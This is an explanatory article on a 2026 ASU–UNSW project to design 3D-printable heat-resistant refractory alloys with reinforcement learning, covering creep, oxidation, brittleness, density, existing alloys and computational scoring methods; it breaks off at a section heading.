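# Designing heat-resistant aerospace alloys with reinforcement learning and 3D printing

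## What the researchers announced in March 2026

Heat-resistant alloys are used where ordinary steel or aluminum would soften, such as in the hot section of a jet engine, a rocket nozzle, or the leading edge of a wing flying at several times the speed of sound. For most of the last century, metallurgists found these alloys by melting a mixture, testing it, changing it a little and melting it again. Two newer techniques may speed up this work: machine learning, which can predict how an untried mixture will behave, and 3D printing, which can turn metal powder into a part without a mold.

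In March 2026, Houlong Zhuang of Arizona State University (ASU) and Vitor Vieira Rielli of UNSW Sydney, in Australia, announced a project that combines AI and 3D printing. Their article, *AI and 3D printing help researchers create heat- and pressure-resistant materials*, appeared in The Conversation, a nonprofit site where academics explain their work to the public.

Zhuang and Rielli want new alloys designed for 3D printing from the start. They argue that engineers designed most of today's refractory alloys, the class of metals with the highest melting points, decades ago and chose the ingredients to suit casting (pouring liquid metal into a mold) or forging (pressing hot metal into shape). Many of these alloys crack, warp or develop internal defects when 3D printed. Yet aerospace companies and armed forces would like to print replacement parts locally and on demand, and to avoid machining,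 which wastes up to 95% of the raw metal, according to the article.

### The materials and the methods

An alloy is a metal that combines two or more elements, and it can have properties that none of them has alone. Steel, for instance, is iron with a little carbon, and is far stronger than pure iron. Metallurgists describe an alloy by its composition, which lists each element and its share, usually in atomic percent (the number of that element's atoms in every hundred).

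Refractory alloys are based on metals such as tungsten, molybdenum, niobium and tantalum. Tungsten melts at about 3,420 °C, compared with 1,455 °C for nickel. Zhuang and Rielli attribute the strength of these alloys at high temperatures to strong bonds between the atoms and to a stable crystal structure, the regular pattern in which the atoms are arranged.

The hottest metal parts of a jet engine today are mostly made of superalloys, heat-resistant alloys that usually have nickel as their base. The University of Toronto's *Self-driving lab leverages AI to develop tough new 3D-printable metal alloys* describes such high-performance alloys as usually containing mainly one element, often nickel or cobalt, with small amounts of up to ten others.

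High-entropy alloys do away with the single base metal. Ibarra-Hoyos, Connors and colleagues (2025), in *From Quantum Annealing to Alloy Discovery*, define them as four or more elements in nearly equal shares. The name comes from configurational entropy, a measure of how many arrangements the different atoms can take on the sites of the crystal:

$$S = -R \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of element $i$ and $R$ is the gas constant. Five elements in equal shares give an entropy of about 1.61 $R$, while nickel with 5% of one other element gives 0.20 $R$. High entropy favors a simple crystal with randomly mixed atoms over ordered compounds that are often brittle.

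Researchers use the name "high-entropy alloy" loosely. The alloy that Ibarra-Hoyos and colleagues designed and made, Al8Cr38Fe50Mn2Ti2, is half iron and more than a third chromium, and the formula gives it a mixing entropy of about 1.07 $R$. An alloy can also be both refractory and high-entropy, such as an equal mix of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten. The March article does not mention high-entropy alloys, so it is unclear whether the project will look for those or for alloys closer to the older recipes.

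Metal 3D printing, also known as additive manufacturing, builds a part in layers from a computer model. In laser powder bed fusion, a common form, a laser melts a pattern into a thin layer of metal powder, the machine spreads fresh powder on top, and the process repeats. Some machines use an electron beam instead. Every spot melts and freezes very quickly, and the effects often stay in the finished part. PSI's *Machine Learning Accelerates Alloy Design for Additive Manufacturing*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, is too sweeping, at least for superalloys, in saying that users typically put printed parts to work as they leave the machine, without the heating or working that often follows casting and forging. In an earlier paper, *On the detailed morphological and chemical evolution of phases* (2021), Vieira Rielli, Piglione and colleagues traced how the heat treatments that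 commonly follow the printing of one nickel alloy change its internal structure. But no later treatment helps a part that has already cracked in half on the build plate, so the alloy's composition has to suit the printer.

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its actions. After each action it receives a reward, a number measuring how good the action was, and over many attempts it shifts toward actions that bring more total reward. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are in games such as chess and Go.

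### The proposed loop

In Zhuang and Rielli's plan, the agent proposes an alloy composition, and a computer scores it by estimating how the alloy would behave. The score serves as the agent's reward. These steps repeat over what the article describes as thousands of possible recipes. The researchers then print the most promising candidates and test them in the laboratory. In what engineers call a closed loop, they return the measurements to the model so that its next predictions rest on better data.

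The process has two cycles that run at very different speeds. A computer does all the proposing and scoring, and it can work through many compositions while a laboratory prepares a single sample. Printing and testing are slow and expensive, and only a few candidates will get that far. During its thousands of practice rounds, the agent therefore learns from predictions rather than tests on real metal. If the scoring program overrates a family of alloys, the agent will propose more alloys from that family, and nothing will correct the error until a printed sample fails. Zhuang and Rielli acknowledge this weakness, naming the scarcity of experimental data on refractory alloys as one of their biggest hurdles.

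The article also describes good alloys as being rewarded and failures as being discarded, which slightly simplifies the method. The agent receives the reward, and it also learns from poor scores which choices to avoid.

A search of thousands of recipes may cover only a small part of the possible alloys. Five metals mixed in steps of 5%, with at least 5% of each, can form 3,876 compositions. Steps of 1%, with at least 1% of each, allow about 3.8 million. Those counts are for a single set of five metals. Alloy designers can draw on nine metals in groups 4 to 6 of the periodic table (titanium, zirconium, hafnium, vanadium, niobium, tantalum, chromium, molybdenum and tungsten). There are 126 ways to choose five of them, which makes more than 470 million compositions at 1% steps.

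The step size matters because a coarse grid can miss a good alloy. Alloy properties do not always change smoothly with composition. Zhuang and Rielli warn that tiny changes in the ingredients can completely alter the result, and Ibarra-Hoyos and colleagues report that small changes in composition can push properties across abrupt thresholds.

These numbers also give some support to the article's claim that redesign by trial and error would take decades. A laboratory that made and tested one alloy every day would need more than ten years to cover the coarse grid for a single set of five metals. But metallurgists use theory and experience to rule out most mixtures in advance, so a fair test would compare the agent with that kind of informed search, or with other algorithms, rather than with brute force.

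The article names five criteria for the score:

- strength at temperatures above 1,000 °C (about 1,800 °F)
- resistance to oxidation, the damage that oxygen does to hot metal
- weight
- cost
- printability, meaning how reliably a printer can make the alloy without cracks, pores or warping

The researchers single out the last of these as crucial. It also most clearly separates their aim from that of earlier alloy designers, who did not have to make their alloys suitable for 3D printing.

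The criteria conflict. Tungsten, for example, raises an alloy's melting point, but it is more than twice as dense as nickel, and it is brittle at room temperature, which makes it hard to print. Since an agent learns from a single number, someone has to decide how much extra weight a gain in strength is worth, and the answer will differ between a spinning turbine blade and a heat shield. Zhuang and Rielli do not say how they will make that trade-off, which elements the agent may use, which learning algorithm they have chosen or how many alloys they plan to print. These omissions are unsurprising in a short article for the general public, but they mean that outsiders can judge only the idea so far, not the design of the system.

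The list doesn't include resistance to creep, the slow deformation of a hot material under constant stress. The article mentions that conventional alloys deform this way, and creep sets the working limit for many engine parts. The researchers introduce their criteria with the word "including", so they may well intend to score it too.

### The two researchers

ASU handles the computational design, and UNSW prints the samples, tests them at high temperatures and studies their microstructure, the pattern of crystals and boundaries visible under a microscope. This division follows each researcher's previous work.

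Zhuang is an associate professor of engineering who earned a doctorate at Cornell and then worked at Princeton. ASU's staff profile, *Houlong Zhuang*, lists quantum mechanical simulation, machine learning and quantum computing as current interests. In an early project with the student Wenjiang Huang, described in ASU's *ML Phase Prediction of High-Entropy Alloys* (2019), the researchers tried three machine-learning methods on a set of 401 known alloys. They wanted to predict each alloy's phase, the kind of crystal its atoms form. Of the 401 alloys, 174 formed a solid solution, the random mixture that high entropy favors; 54 formed intermetallics, which are ordered compounds; and 173 formed both.

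Zhuang later tried the same task on quantum computers. In *Quantum machine-learning phase prediction of high-entropy alloys*, Brown and Zhuang (2023) trained an ordinary neural network to predict an alloy's phase from its composition, then compared it with a partly quantum version. The quantum version was about as accurate on a simulated quantum computer but slightly less accurate on real quantum processors, which they attributed to the fragility of the hardware's quantum bits. The US National Science Foundation has awarded Zhuang $537,000 for this line of work, according to ASU News' *When quantum computing meets alloy design*.

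In the abstract of an invited talk, *Exploration of New High-Entropy Materials Enabled by Quantum Computing*, Zhuang and Brown described choosing the elements and their proportions as the common difficulty across high-entropy materials. The 2026 project addresses the same problem with a different tool, a new agent that has to make this choice. The March article does not mention quantum computers.

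Rielli's background is in laboratory research. UNSW's *Dr Vitor Vieira Rielli* lists a doctorate from UNSW, a research visit to the Max Planck Institute for Sustainable Materials in Germany, and many papers on nickel superalloys, including Alloy 718 in forged engine disks and IN738 printed with an electron beam. Several of the papers deal with features a few nanometers across, a scale at which Rielli has used atom probe microscopy. This technique pulls atoms off the tip of a very fine needle and identifies them one by one, so researchers can map which elements have gathered at a boundary between crystals. It should also work well on printed refractory alloys, where small amounts of impurity at the boundaries can determine whether a part cracks.

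Still, both researchers are moving into areas that are new to them. Knowing an alloy's phase is a useful start, but it does not establish the alloy's strength at 1,000 °C or whether it will withstand 3D printing. None of the papers on Rielli's UNSW page is about a refractory alloy.

### How far the work had got

In March 2026, Zhuang and Rielli said their collaboration was in its early stages. They were still building the model and assembling its training databases, and they expected to select the first compositions for printing and testing later in the year. They also wrote that they were working with unnamed defense research agencies to match the research to real needs and prepare for larger programs.

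UNSW's website gives a different account in a summary above that text. The summary says that AI models are designing alloys that "have been 3D-printed and tested in the lab", with the results already feeding back into the AI. If that were true, the loop would have been completed at least once by March.

The body of the article is more reliable than the summary line, because Zhuang and Rielli wrote it and know what their own laboratories have done. The summary line probably came from a web editor at UNSW, since it is missing from the copy of the article that the radio station AM 920 The Answer republished. The body is also more specific. It describes the model as unfinished and the first candidates as not yet chosen, so nobody can have tested alloys that the model designed. Much of the article explains the plan in the present tense ("The AI evaluates each candidate"), and someone who skimmed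 it could think the work was already under way. The article's one example of success, NASA's printed alloy GRX-810, came from a different team.

Searches of news, the web and scientific preprints in early December 2026 found no candidate alloy, paper or grant from the collaboration. In April 2026, the Arizona Board of Regents' profile of Zhuang listed five funded projects: the quantum-computing award, which runs to the end of 2027, two projects on recycling plastic and two on capturing carbon dioxide. These searches could have missed a grant listed only in a funding agency's own register. The lack of results is weak evidence of trouble, because the researchers had promised only to choose their first compositions in 2026, which they could do without announcing it.

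Other groups have gone further with the same idea. *Compositional design of multicomponent alloys using reinforcement learning*, for example, describes a closed loop in which an agent chose compositions and researchers then made and measured the alloys by hand. The target was a phase-change alloy, valued for how its crystal structure changes with temperature. The work showed that such a loop can run with real metal, but it did not address the problems of extreme heat or 3D printing.

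## What extreme heat demands of a metal

A metal usually fails from heat well before it melts. It softens and bends under a load it could carry when cold. It also creeps, or deforms slowly, under loads too small to bend it at once, and its surface reacts with the air. Parts in a jet engine face all of this for thousands of hours.

### Softening and creep

Engineers measure softening by the yield strength, the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently. They give it in megapascals (MPa); 100 MPa is roughly the weight of 10 kilograms hanging from every square millimeter of metal. Permanent deformation happens mostly through dislocations, lines in the crystal along which atoms are misaligned with their neighbors. As a dislocation glides, one part of the crystal slips over the next by a single atomic spacing. Foreign atoms, hard particles and the boundaries between crystals strengthen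 the metal by obstructing this motion.

Heat weakens these obstacles because atoms start to change places quickly. Particles grow coarse, and dislocations get past them. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Nature publishes XJTU breakthrough with new ultra-high temperature ductile alloy* (2026) puts this weakening at 0.5 to 0.6 of the melting temperature in kelvin, which is about 590 to 760 °C for nickel and 1,570 to 1,940 °C for tungsten.

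Nickel superalloys are an exception to this rule. At 1,100 °C they are at about 80% of nickel's melting temperature and can still carry a load. Much of their strength comes from tiny particles of Ni3Al, a compound in which the nickel and aluminum atoms keep to separate sites. *Characterization of γ′ Precipitates in Cast Ni-Based Superalloy* describes this compound as very rigid, so dislocations in the softer metal around it have trouble getting through. But the particles begin to degrade above about 1,100 °C, according to *A Low-Cost, Strong, and Ductile Single-Phase Nb-Based Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloy* (Nahin, Pustelnik and colleagues, 2026), and that temperature is already close to the melting point. Inconel 718, a common engine superalloy, melts at about 1,210 °C. Its yield strength is above 1,000 MPa up to 650 °C but only 138 MPa at 982 °C, according to figures cited in *Mechanical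 Properties of Nb25Mo25Ta25W25 and V20Nb20Mo20Ta20W20 Refractory High-Entropy Alloys* (Miracle, Senkov and colleagues, 2011).

Sources differ slightly on the highest temperature superalloys can withstand. *Novel Metal Alloy Withstands Extreme Conditions* (2025), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, gives 1,100 °C at most, while the review *Research Progress on Thermal Insulation Material Systems for High-Speed Aircrafts* gives about 1,200 °C. The limit depends on the load, and a combustion chamber liner carries far less than a turbine blade. A higher limit would let turbines run hotter, and Martin Heilmaier of KIT estimates that an increase of just 100 °C could cut a turbine's fuel use by about 5%.

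Yield strength comes from a test that lasts minutes. Over months, a hot part can stretch out of shape at a much lower stress. In *Creep Behavior of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025), Zhang, Glatzel and colleagues give the usual equation for the steady stage of creep:

$$\dot{\varepsilon} = A\,\sigma^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{Q_c}{RT}\right)$$

Here $\dot{\varepsilon}$ is the creep rate (the fraction of its length by which the metal stretches per unit time), $\sigma$ is the stress, $T$ is the temperature in kelvin, and $R$ is the gas constant. The activation energy $Q_c$ is the barrier that atoms must overcome in the step that controls creep. $A$ is a constant for the material, and the exponent $n$ depends on the mechanism. It is 1 when atoms diffuse from one side of a crystal to the other, 4 to 6 when dislocations climb around obstacles, and 8 or more when particles pin the dislocations.

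Creep rate depends strongly on both stress and temperature. With $n = 5$, doubling the stress makes creep 32 times as fast. For the high-entropy alloy CrMnFeCoNi, tests between 650 and 700 °C gave an activation energy of 303 kJ/mol. At that value, warming the alloy across this range speeds up creep more than sevenfold.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy alloys mostly resist creep less well than some researchers had hoped, and that those with a single phase often do worse than commercial alloys. The researchers had expected the mix of different atoms to slow diffusion and so suppress creep. Adding more elements does not reliably help either, since CrCoNi resists creep better than CrMnFeCoNi, which has the same three metals plus manganese and iron. Alloys that also contain hard particles look more promising, and printing can introduce some of these particles. In one comparison,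 CrCoNi made by laser powder bed fusion had greater creep strength than the conventionally made alloy because the process had scattered fine oxides through the metal.

The review also notes that papers often report $n$ and $Q_c$ but omit $A$, which is needed to calculate the creep rate. This gap matters to anyone assembling a training database.

### Melting points and weight

Refractory metals have much higher melting points than most other metals. The table's third column shows half of each metal's absolute melting temperature, converted to Celsius, as a rough guide to the temperature at which it begins to soften.

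| Metal | Melting point (°C) | Half the absolute melting temperature (°C) | Density (g/cm³) | Atomic mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 1,455 | 590 | 8.9 | 58.7 |
| Niobium | 2,477 | 1,100 | 8.57 | 92.9 |
| Molybdenum | 2,623 | 1,170 | 10.28 | 96.0 |
| Tantalum | 3,017 | 1,370 | 16.65 | 180.9 |
| Tungsten | 3,422 | 1,570 | 19.25 | 183.8 |

Niobium is the bargain here: it is slightly lighter than nickel and melts about 1,000 °C higher. Tantalum, like tungsten, is far heavier.

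The density of a mixture is fairly easy to estimate. Senkov, Miracle and colleagues (2011), in *Refractory High-Entropy Alloys*, divide the total mass of the atoms by the total volume they would take up as pure metals:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i c_i A_i}{\sum_i c_i A_i/\rho_i}$$

In this formula $c_i$ is the share of element $i$, $A_i$ its atomic mass and $\rho_i$ its density. For equal parts of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten, take one mole of each:

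$$\rho = \frac{92.9+96.0+180.9+183.8}{10.84+9.33+10.87+9.55} = \frac{553.6\ \text{g}}{40.59\ \text{cm}^3} = 13.64\ \text{g/cm}^3$$

Nickel superalloys have densities of 8 to 9 g/cm³, so this alloy is more than 50% denser. Senkov and colleagues made it and measured 13.75 g/cm³, slightly above the calculated value. They suggested that the atoms might be partly ordered, but the sample's composition may explain the difference. Their electron probe measured an average of 26.4% tungsten rather than 25%, and the formula gives 13.75 g/cm³ for the measured composition.

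Weight matters most in parts that spin, because a turbine blade's own mass pulls on its root. Engineers therefore compare alloys by specific strength, which is yield strength divided by density. At 1,000 °C the four-metal refractory alloy yields at 548 MPa, which gives a specific strength of about 40 MPa per g/cm³. Inconel 718, with a density of about 8.2 g/cm³, has a specific strength of about 17 at 982 °C. The refractory alloy is four times as strong, but only 2.4 times as strong for its weight. At 600 °C, Inconel 718 has about three times the specific strength of the refractory alloy.

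Inconel 718 is also easy to outperform at 1,000 °C, since engine makers generally keep it below 800 °C and use stronger superalloys in the hottest blades.

### Oxidation

Hot metal survives in air when its first layer of oxide is dense enough to protect what lies beneath. Oxygen or metal atoms then have to diffuse through the layer to react, and the thicker it gets, the longer that takes. The result is the parabolic law:

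$$x^2 = kt$$

Here $x$ is the oxide's thickness, $t$ is time, and $k$ is a rate constant that rises steeply with temperature. Ten times the exposure time makes the layer only about 3.2 times as thick. If the oxide is porous or keeps cracking, air reaches fresh metal and the thickness grows in proportion to time.

Hinrichs, Winkens and colleagues (2025) heated chromium-molybdenum alloys from KIT in air at 800 °C for 100 hours, with repeated cooling (*A ductile chromium–molybdenum alloy resistant to high-temperature oxidation*). The alloy without silicon grew a porous oxide at a steady rate, reaching 91 micrometers, while a cast sample with 3% silicon formed a dense layer of 1.7 micrometers. The growth of this dense layer was parabolic, meaning it slowed as the layer thickened.

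At 1,100 °C, the rate constant for a heat-treated sample with silicon was 6.3 × 10⁻¹² cm²/s. Over 100 hours (360,000 seconds), the parabolic law predicts an oxide layer 15 micrometers thick, and the researchers measured 14. But the sample gained much less weight than that much oxide should have added, because molybdenum oxide evaporated. The paper's measurements show that the protection is already incomplete at 1,100 °C, although KIT's announcement raises the prospect of parts that work at temperatures well above that.

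According to *Preparation of an MHC Alloy by Direct Doping of HfC*, molybdenum starts to oxidize in air at about 300 °C, and at higher temperatures its oxide, MoO3, evaporates, causing serious weight loss. In the worst cases the part disintegrates, a failure called pesting. Tungsten also forms a volatile oxide. The review *High-Temperature Oxidation of High-Entropic Alloys* reports that vanadium's oxide melts easily and that the oxides of titanium, zirconium and hafnium adhere poorly to the metal. Niobium oxidizes readily above 400 °C, and the oxygen makes it brittle.

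Chromium is the most helpful of the nine metals in groups 4 to 6 against oxidation. In *High-Temperature Oxidation of NbTi-Bearing Refractory Medium- and High-Entropy Alloys*, Lin, Lien and colleagues (2024) held six alloys at 1,000 °C for 20 hours and found that more chromium promoted protective oxides. Above about 1,000 °C, though, the oxide on chromium alloys tends to flake off and let in nitrogen.

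For these reasons, many of the hottest uses of tungsten and molybdenum, such as the rotating anodes of X-ray tubes, are in a vacuum. In air, refractory metal parts generally need a coating, and a chip in the coating can expose the metal.

### Why refractory metals crack when cold

Nickel bends easily at room temperature, while tungsten tends to snap, because dislocations move differently in the two metals. Nickel atoms form a face-centered cubic crystal, in which dislocations move easily even at low temperatures. Tungsten, molybdenum, niobium and tantalum have a body-centered cubic crystal, with an atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. These metals deform mostly through the movement of screw dislocations, around which the layers of atoms wind like a spiral staircase.

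The core of a screw dislocation in such a crystal spreads over several planes, which holds it in place. *The Taming of the Screw* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) puts the stress needed to move one in tungsten on the scale of gigapascals, or thousands of MPa. Heat can push a short stretch of the dislocation line forward into the next row of atoms, which rarely happens in cold metal. This leaves a kink at each end of the stretch, and the two kinks move apart until the rest of the line has caught up.

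Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack. If dislocations can move, they blunt the tip and relieve the stress. Otherwise, the bonds ahead of the tip break and the crack spreads rapidly. The metal switches between these behaviors at its ductile-to-brittle transition temperature. *Direct prediction of the solute softening-to-hardening transition in W-Re alloys* (2017) gives typical values for tungsten of about 200 to 250 °C after arc melting, and 290 to 370 °C for wrought and recrystallized metal.

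Simulations can reproduce this contest, but they can't yet give the right temperature for the change from brittle to ductile. Mistry and Mahata (2026), in *Atomistic Indicators of the Ductile-to-Brittle Transition in Polycrystalline Tungsten*, pulled apart a simulated block of about 1.2 million atoms that contained a crack and found a broad change in behavior around 600 °C. They warn against treating this as a real transition temperature. The simulation covers such a short time that they had to stretch the metal hundreds of billions of times faster than in a standard laboratory test, which leaves dislocations little time to move.

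How a metal was processed also affects how brittle it is. Severe rolling can make tungsten ductile at room temperature, while heating it until new crystals form makes it more brittle, according to *Ductility and Brittle Fracture of Tungsten by Disconnection Pile-up on Twin Boundaries* (2026). A model given only an alloy's composition therefore cannot fully predict whether a part will crack.

Composition still has a strong influence, and rhenium is the classic example. Wang and colleagues used quantum mechanical calculations to compare the energy of each alloy's normal crystal structure with that of its face-centered cubic form. A smaller gap between the two makes it easier for screw dislocations to move. At 20% rhenium, the gap is 0.73 of its value in pure tungsten, and their fitted formula gives a barrier to dislocation movement about a quarter as high. Tantalum has the opposite effect in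 tungsten.

The elements that help tungsten and molybdenum lie to their right in the periodic table, while those that help vanadium lie to its left. An agent trained mostly on tungsten alloys could learn a rule that is backward for vanadium.

### Alloys in use and in the laboratory

Most refractory alloys now in service avoid one weakness by accepting another. C-103, which manufacturers use for rocket nozzles, is niobium with 10% hafnium, 1% titanium and 0.7% zirconium by weight. It is easy to form and weld but not especially strong. Nahin and colleagues say it costs over $500 per kilogram, largely because of the hafnium, and over $2,500 per kilogram as powder for printing.

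TZM is molybdenum with about 0.5% titanium, 0.08% zirconium and a trace of carbon. Fine carbide particles help it stay strong when hot. It is used in furnace parts and forging dies, but needs the usual protection from air. Tungsten-rhenium alloys are used in high-temperature thermocouples and X-ray anodes. Many commercial versions with more than 25% rhenium stay ductile below room temperature, but rhenium is one of the rarest and most expensive metals.

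High-entropy alloys offered a way to look beyond these recipes. Around 2010, a group at the US Air Force Research Laboratory made the first two refractory ones: the mix of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten in the density example, and a version with vanadium. Miracle and colleagues squeezed small cylinders of each and recorded these yield strengths:

| Temperature (°C) | NbMoTaW (MPa) | VNbMoTaW (MPa) |
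|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1,058 | 1,246 |
| 600 | 561 | 862 |
| 1,000 | 548 | 842 |
| 1,200 | 506 | 735 |
| 1,400 | 421 | 656 |
| 1,600 | 405 | 477 |

At 1,600 °C, where any nickel alloy would be liquid, both alloys still had yield strengths above 400 MPa. The test conditions favored them, however. The hot tests took place in a vacuum, which prevented oxidation, and compression tends to close cracks that tension would open. Even in compression, both alloys split at room temperature after about 2% permanent strain. The version with vanadium also weakened quickly once it began to deform. At 1,600 °C, its strength fell from 477 MPa to 110 MPa by the end of the test as new crystals formed in the metal.

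Other mixtures have the reverse problem. An equal mix of hafnium, niobium, tantalum, titanium and zirconium is ductile when cold but weak when hot. Toughness, or resistance to crack growth, also varies widely. Berkeley Lab (2024) describes most refractory alloys of this kind as among the most brittle metals on record, but Nb45Ta25Ti15Hf15 was more than 25 times as tough as typical ones at room temperature.

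In June 2026, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China reported in *Nature* a tantalum alloy that can bear loads at 2,400 °C. According to *Chinese Researchers Make Progress in Developing New Ultrahigh-Temperature Alloys* (NSFC, 2026), an account from the Chinese science agency that funded the work, the alloy yields in tension at about 200 MPa at 2,000 °C and about 100 MPa at 2,400 °C. Conventional tantalum alloys can carry 100 MPa only up to temperatures about 500 °C lower. At room temperature, the new alloy has a tensile strength above 800 MPa and stretches by 35% before breaking. *How Chinese scientists created an alloy that can survive 2,400 degrees Celsius* (Zhang, 2026) reports possible uses in aerospace, hypersonic vehicles and nuclear reactors.

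The base metal is tantalum with 12% tungsten and 1% rhenium by weight, to which the team added a little hafnium boride. Oxygen, which is always present in such metals as an impurity, reacts with the hafnium to form hafnium oxide particles about 50 nanometers across, freeing the boron. The boron moves quickly to the boundaries between crystals and keeps oxides from forming there, so the particles are spread through the inside of the crystals. Boron also gathers around each particle and keeps it from growing too large. The particles can then block dislocations without weakening the boundaries.

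That combination of hot strength and cold ductility is rare, but the alloy is heavy. The density formula gives about 17 g/cm³ for its base metal, twice the density of a superalloy. NSFC reports better creep resistance than earlier refractory alloys but gives no creep rates and reports no test of how long the alloy lasts in hot air. Tantalum oxidizes readily, so the alloy would probably need a coating or an airless environment.

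A coarse search grid would also miss this recipe because its steps are too large to include 1% rhenium or a little boron, and the benefit depends on where the particles form. An agent could find a similar recipe only if its designers allowed small additions and the scoring program could predict their effects.

### How improving one property harms another

Strength and ductility conflict because obstacles to dislocations make a metal stronger, but dislocations must move to blunt a crack. Niobium alloys need 20 to 30% tungsten by weight to stay strong at 1,400 °C, according to *Electron Beam Melting of Niobium Alloys from Blended Powders* (Hankwitz, Ledford and colleagues, 2021). But alloys with that much tungsten have so little ductility that they are hard to forge or cast.

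Improving an alloy's oxidation resistance can make it less ductile. Hinrichs and colleagues write that refractory alloys rich in aluminum and chromium can resist oxidation up to 1,500 °C, but the aluminum also promotes an ordered arrangement of atoms, and the metal loses all its ductility at room temperature. Their own alloy uses a little silicon instead. Heat treatment reduced its weight loss at 1,100 °C, but also cut the compression it could take at room temperature from 9–15% to 4–6% at peak stress.

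Nahin and colleagues had to balance several of these effects when they designed Nb45Ta15Ti20V20 as a cheaper alternative to C-103. Vanadium atoms are smaller than the others, so they distort the crystal, which strengthens it. Vanadium also makes the alloy lighter, but too much lowers the melting point, and beyond 20% the extra distortion tapers off. Titanium also saves weight, but too much makes the crystal structure unstable. Tantalum is heavy and expensive, so the researchers replaced much of it with niobium.

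The resulting alloy has a density of 8.67 g/cm³, stretches by 11.6% at room temperature and is about 40% stronger than ordinary C-103 at 1,300 °C. The team estimates that it costs about $130 per kilogram, a twentieth of the price of C-103 powder. That comparison overstates the savings, because the $130 covers only the raw metals and not the cost of turning them into printable powder.

A sample that the researchers had heat-treated to form new crystals broke without stretching at 900 °C, although samples given the same treatment were ductile at room temperature and 1,300 °C. Titanium had collected at the crystal boundaries in a brittle phase, which oxygen and nitrogen impurities help stabilize. The team's phase calculation had predicted a single, uniform crystal structure down to 500 °C. A rolled sample of the same composition, tested at 900 °C without the heat treatment, stretched by 70%.

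## How a computer scores an alloy that has never been made

Nobody can measure an alloy that does not exist yet, so the agent's reward has to come from a prediction. Zhuang and Rielli had not finished their scoring program in March, but comparable programs from other groups mostly follow the same sequence of steps. They describe the elements with numbers, predict which crystals the mixture will form, estimate properties such as strength, and combine the estimates into one score.

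### Turning a recipe into numbers

The simplest input is the composition itself. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MATAI*, give their neural network the share of each of 118 elements and leave it to find the patterns. (A neural network is a large formula whose many constants a computer adjusts until it fits a set of examples.)

With only a hundred or so alloys to learn from, researchers usually supply descriptors instead. These are properties of the mixture that a computer can calculate from known properties of the elements. Two common forms are:

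$$\bar{p} = \sum_i c_i\,p_i \qquad\qquad \delta = \sqrt{\sum_i c_i\left(1-\frac{r_i}{\bar{r}}\right)^2}$$

The average $\bar{p}$ of any property $p$ weights each element's value by its share $c_i$. The size mismatch $\delta$ measures how much the atomic radii $r_i$ differ from their average $\bar{r}$. Atoms of different sizes distort the crystal and strengthen it. The equal mix of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten has an average melting point of 2,885 °C, 5.5 valence (outer) electrons per atom and a size mismatch of about 2.3%.

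Descriptors let a model apply what it learned from niobium to tantalum, since the two have the same number of valence electrons and nearly the same size. But descriptors also lose information. An equal mix of niobium and molybdenum has as many valence electrons per atom as an equal mix of tantalum and tungsten, and almost the same size mismatch, but the density formula gives 9.4 g/cm³ for the niobium mix and 17.9 g/cm³ for the tantalum mix. A model needs enough descriptors to distinguish such alloys.

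### Which crystals will form

The next step is to predict the alloy's phases. An alloy that may bend as a uniform solid solution can crack if a little of an ordered compound forms along its crystal boundaries.

Zhuang's 2019 study sorted alloys into three classes: solid solution, intermetallic compound, or both. According to ASU, it used three algorithms: k-nearest neighbors, which gives an alloy the class of the known alloys most like it; a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes; and a neural network. The neural network did best, sorting about 74% of the test alloys correctly. Always guessing "solid solution" would have been right for 43% of the full set.

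More recently, *Enhanced phase prediction of high-entropy alloys* (2025) reported an average accuracy of 94.77%, helped by data augmentation, which adds artificial examples to the training set. The test alloys were different, so better methods may not explain all of the improvement. These labels are also crude, since "both" covers an alloy with 2% of a brittle compound as well as one with 60%.

A thermodynamic calculation gives the amounts. Engineers call the method CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams". Its databases hold an equation for the free energy of each possible phase, fitted largely to data on mixtures of two or three elements. The software looks for the combination of phases with the lowest total:

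$$G = \sum_{\varphi} f_\varphi\, G_\varphi(x_\varphi, T)$$

Here $f_\varphi$ is the fraction of the alloy in phase $\varphi$, and $x_\varphi$ is that phase's composition. The phase compositions, weighted by their fractions, must add up to the alloy's overall composition.

Entropy lowers an alloy's free energy in proportion to temperature. For five elements in equal shares, random mixing lowers it by about 17 kJ/mol at 1,000 °C but only 4 kJ/mol at room temperature. An ordered compound whose bonds are stronger by 10 kJ/mol would therefore be less stable than the random mixture at 1,000 °C but more stable at room temperature. This is why an alloy that is uniform in the furnace can form a brittle phase as it cools.

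The calculation assumes that the atoms have time to reach their most stable arrangement, which they don't in a 3D printer. It also has to extend equations for two or three elements to mixtures of five, and it can miss a phase, as it missed the brittle one in Nahin and colleagues' niobium alloy.

A single thermodynamic calculation is quick compared with an experiment, but millions are slow, so a surrogate model fitted to the software's results can replace it. *Uncertainty-aware phase fraction prediction and active-learning-guided out-of-domain discovery* (Shargh, Stiles and El-Awady, April 2026) describes a surrogate for alloys of three to five elements. The team drew 70,000 random compositions, ran the thermodynamic software on each at seven temperatures, and removed the roughly 1% of cases where the software failed or there was too little data, leaving 484,065 examples. The team's earlier,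 similar surrogates ran about 100 times as fast as the software they imitated.

Their network predicts a range of likely values. For one titanium-aluminum-vanadium alloy with some niobium and cobalt, the software calculated that 91% of the metal would be in the body-centered cubic phase, and the network predicted 95%, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points. Across the test set, the network's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the amount of that phase, and for 89 to 99% in the other five phases.

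The researchers also checked how many of the full model's 41 descriptors they needed. With only the top five, the body-centered cubic score fell from 98% to 63%, and the prediction for the same alloy dropped to 71% with an uncertainty of 18 points. With twelve descriptors, the score returned to 98%.

These figures measure agreement with the thermodynamic software, and the network will repeat any mistake the software makes. The test was probably also easier than predicting a truly new alloy. Most compositions appear at seven temperatures, so the random tenth of the data used for testing is likely to include alloys the network had already trained on at a neighboring temperature. Although the paper is about refractory alloys, its nine elements do not include tungsten, molybdenum or tantalum, so Zhuang and Rielli could borrow the method but would have to retrain the network.

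### Calculating from the electrons up

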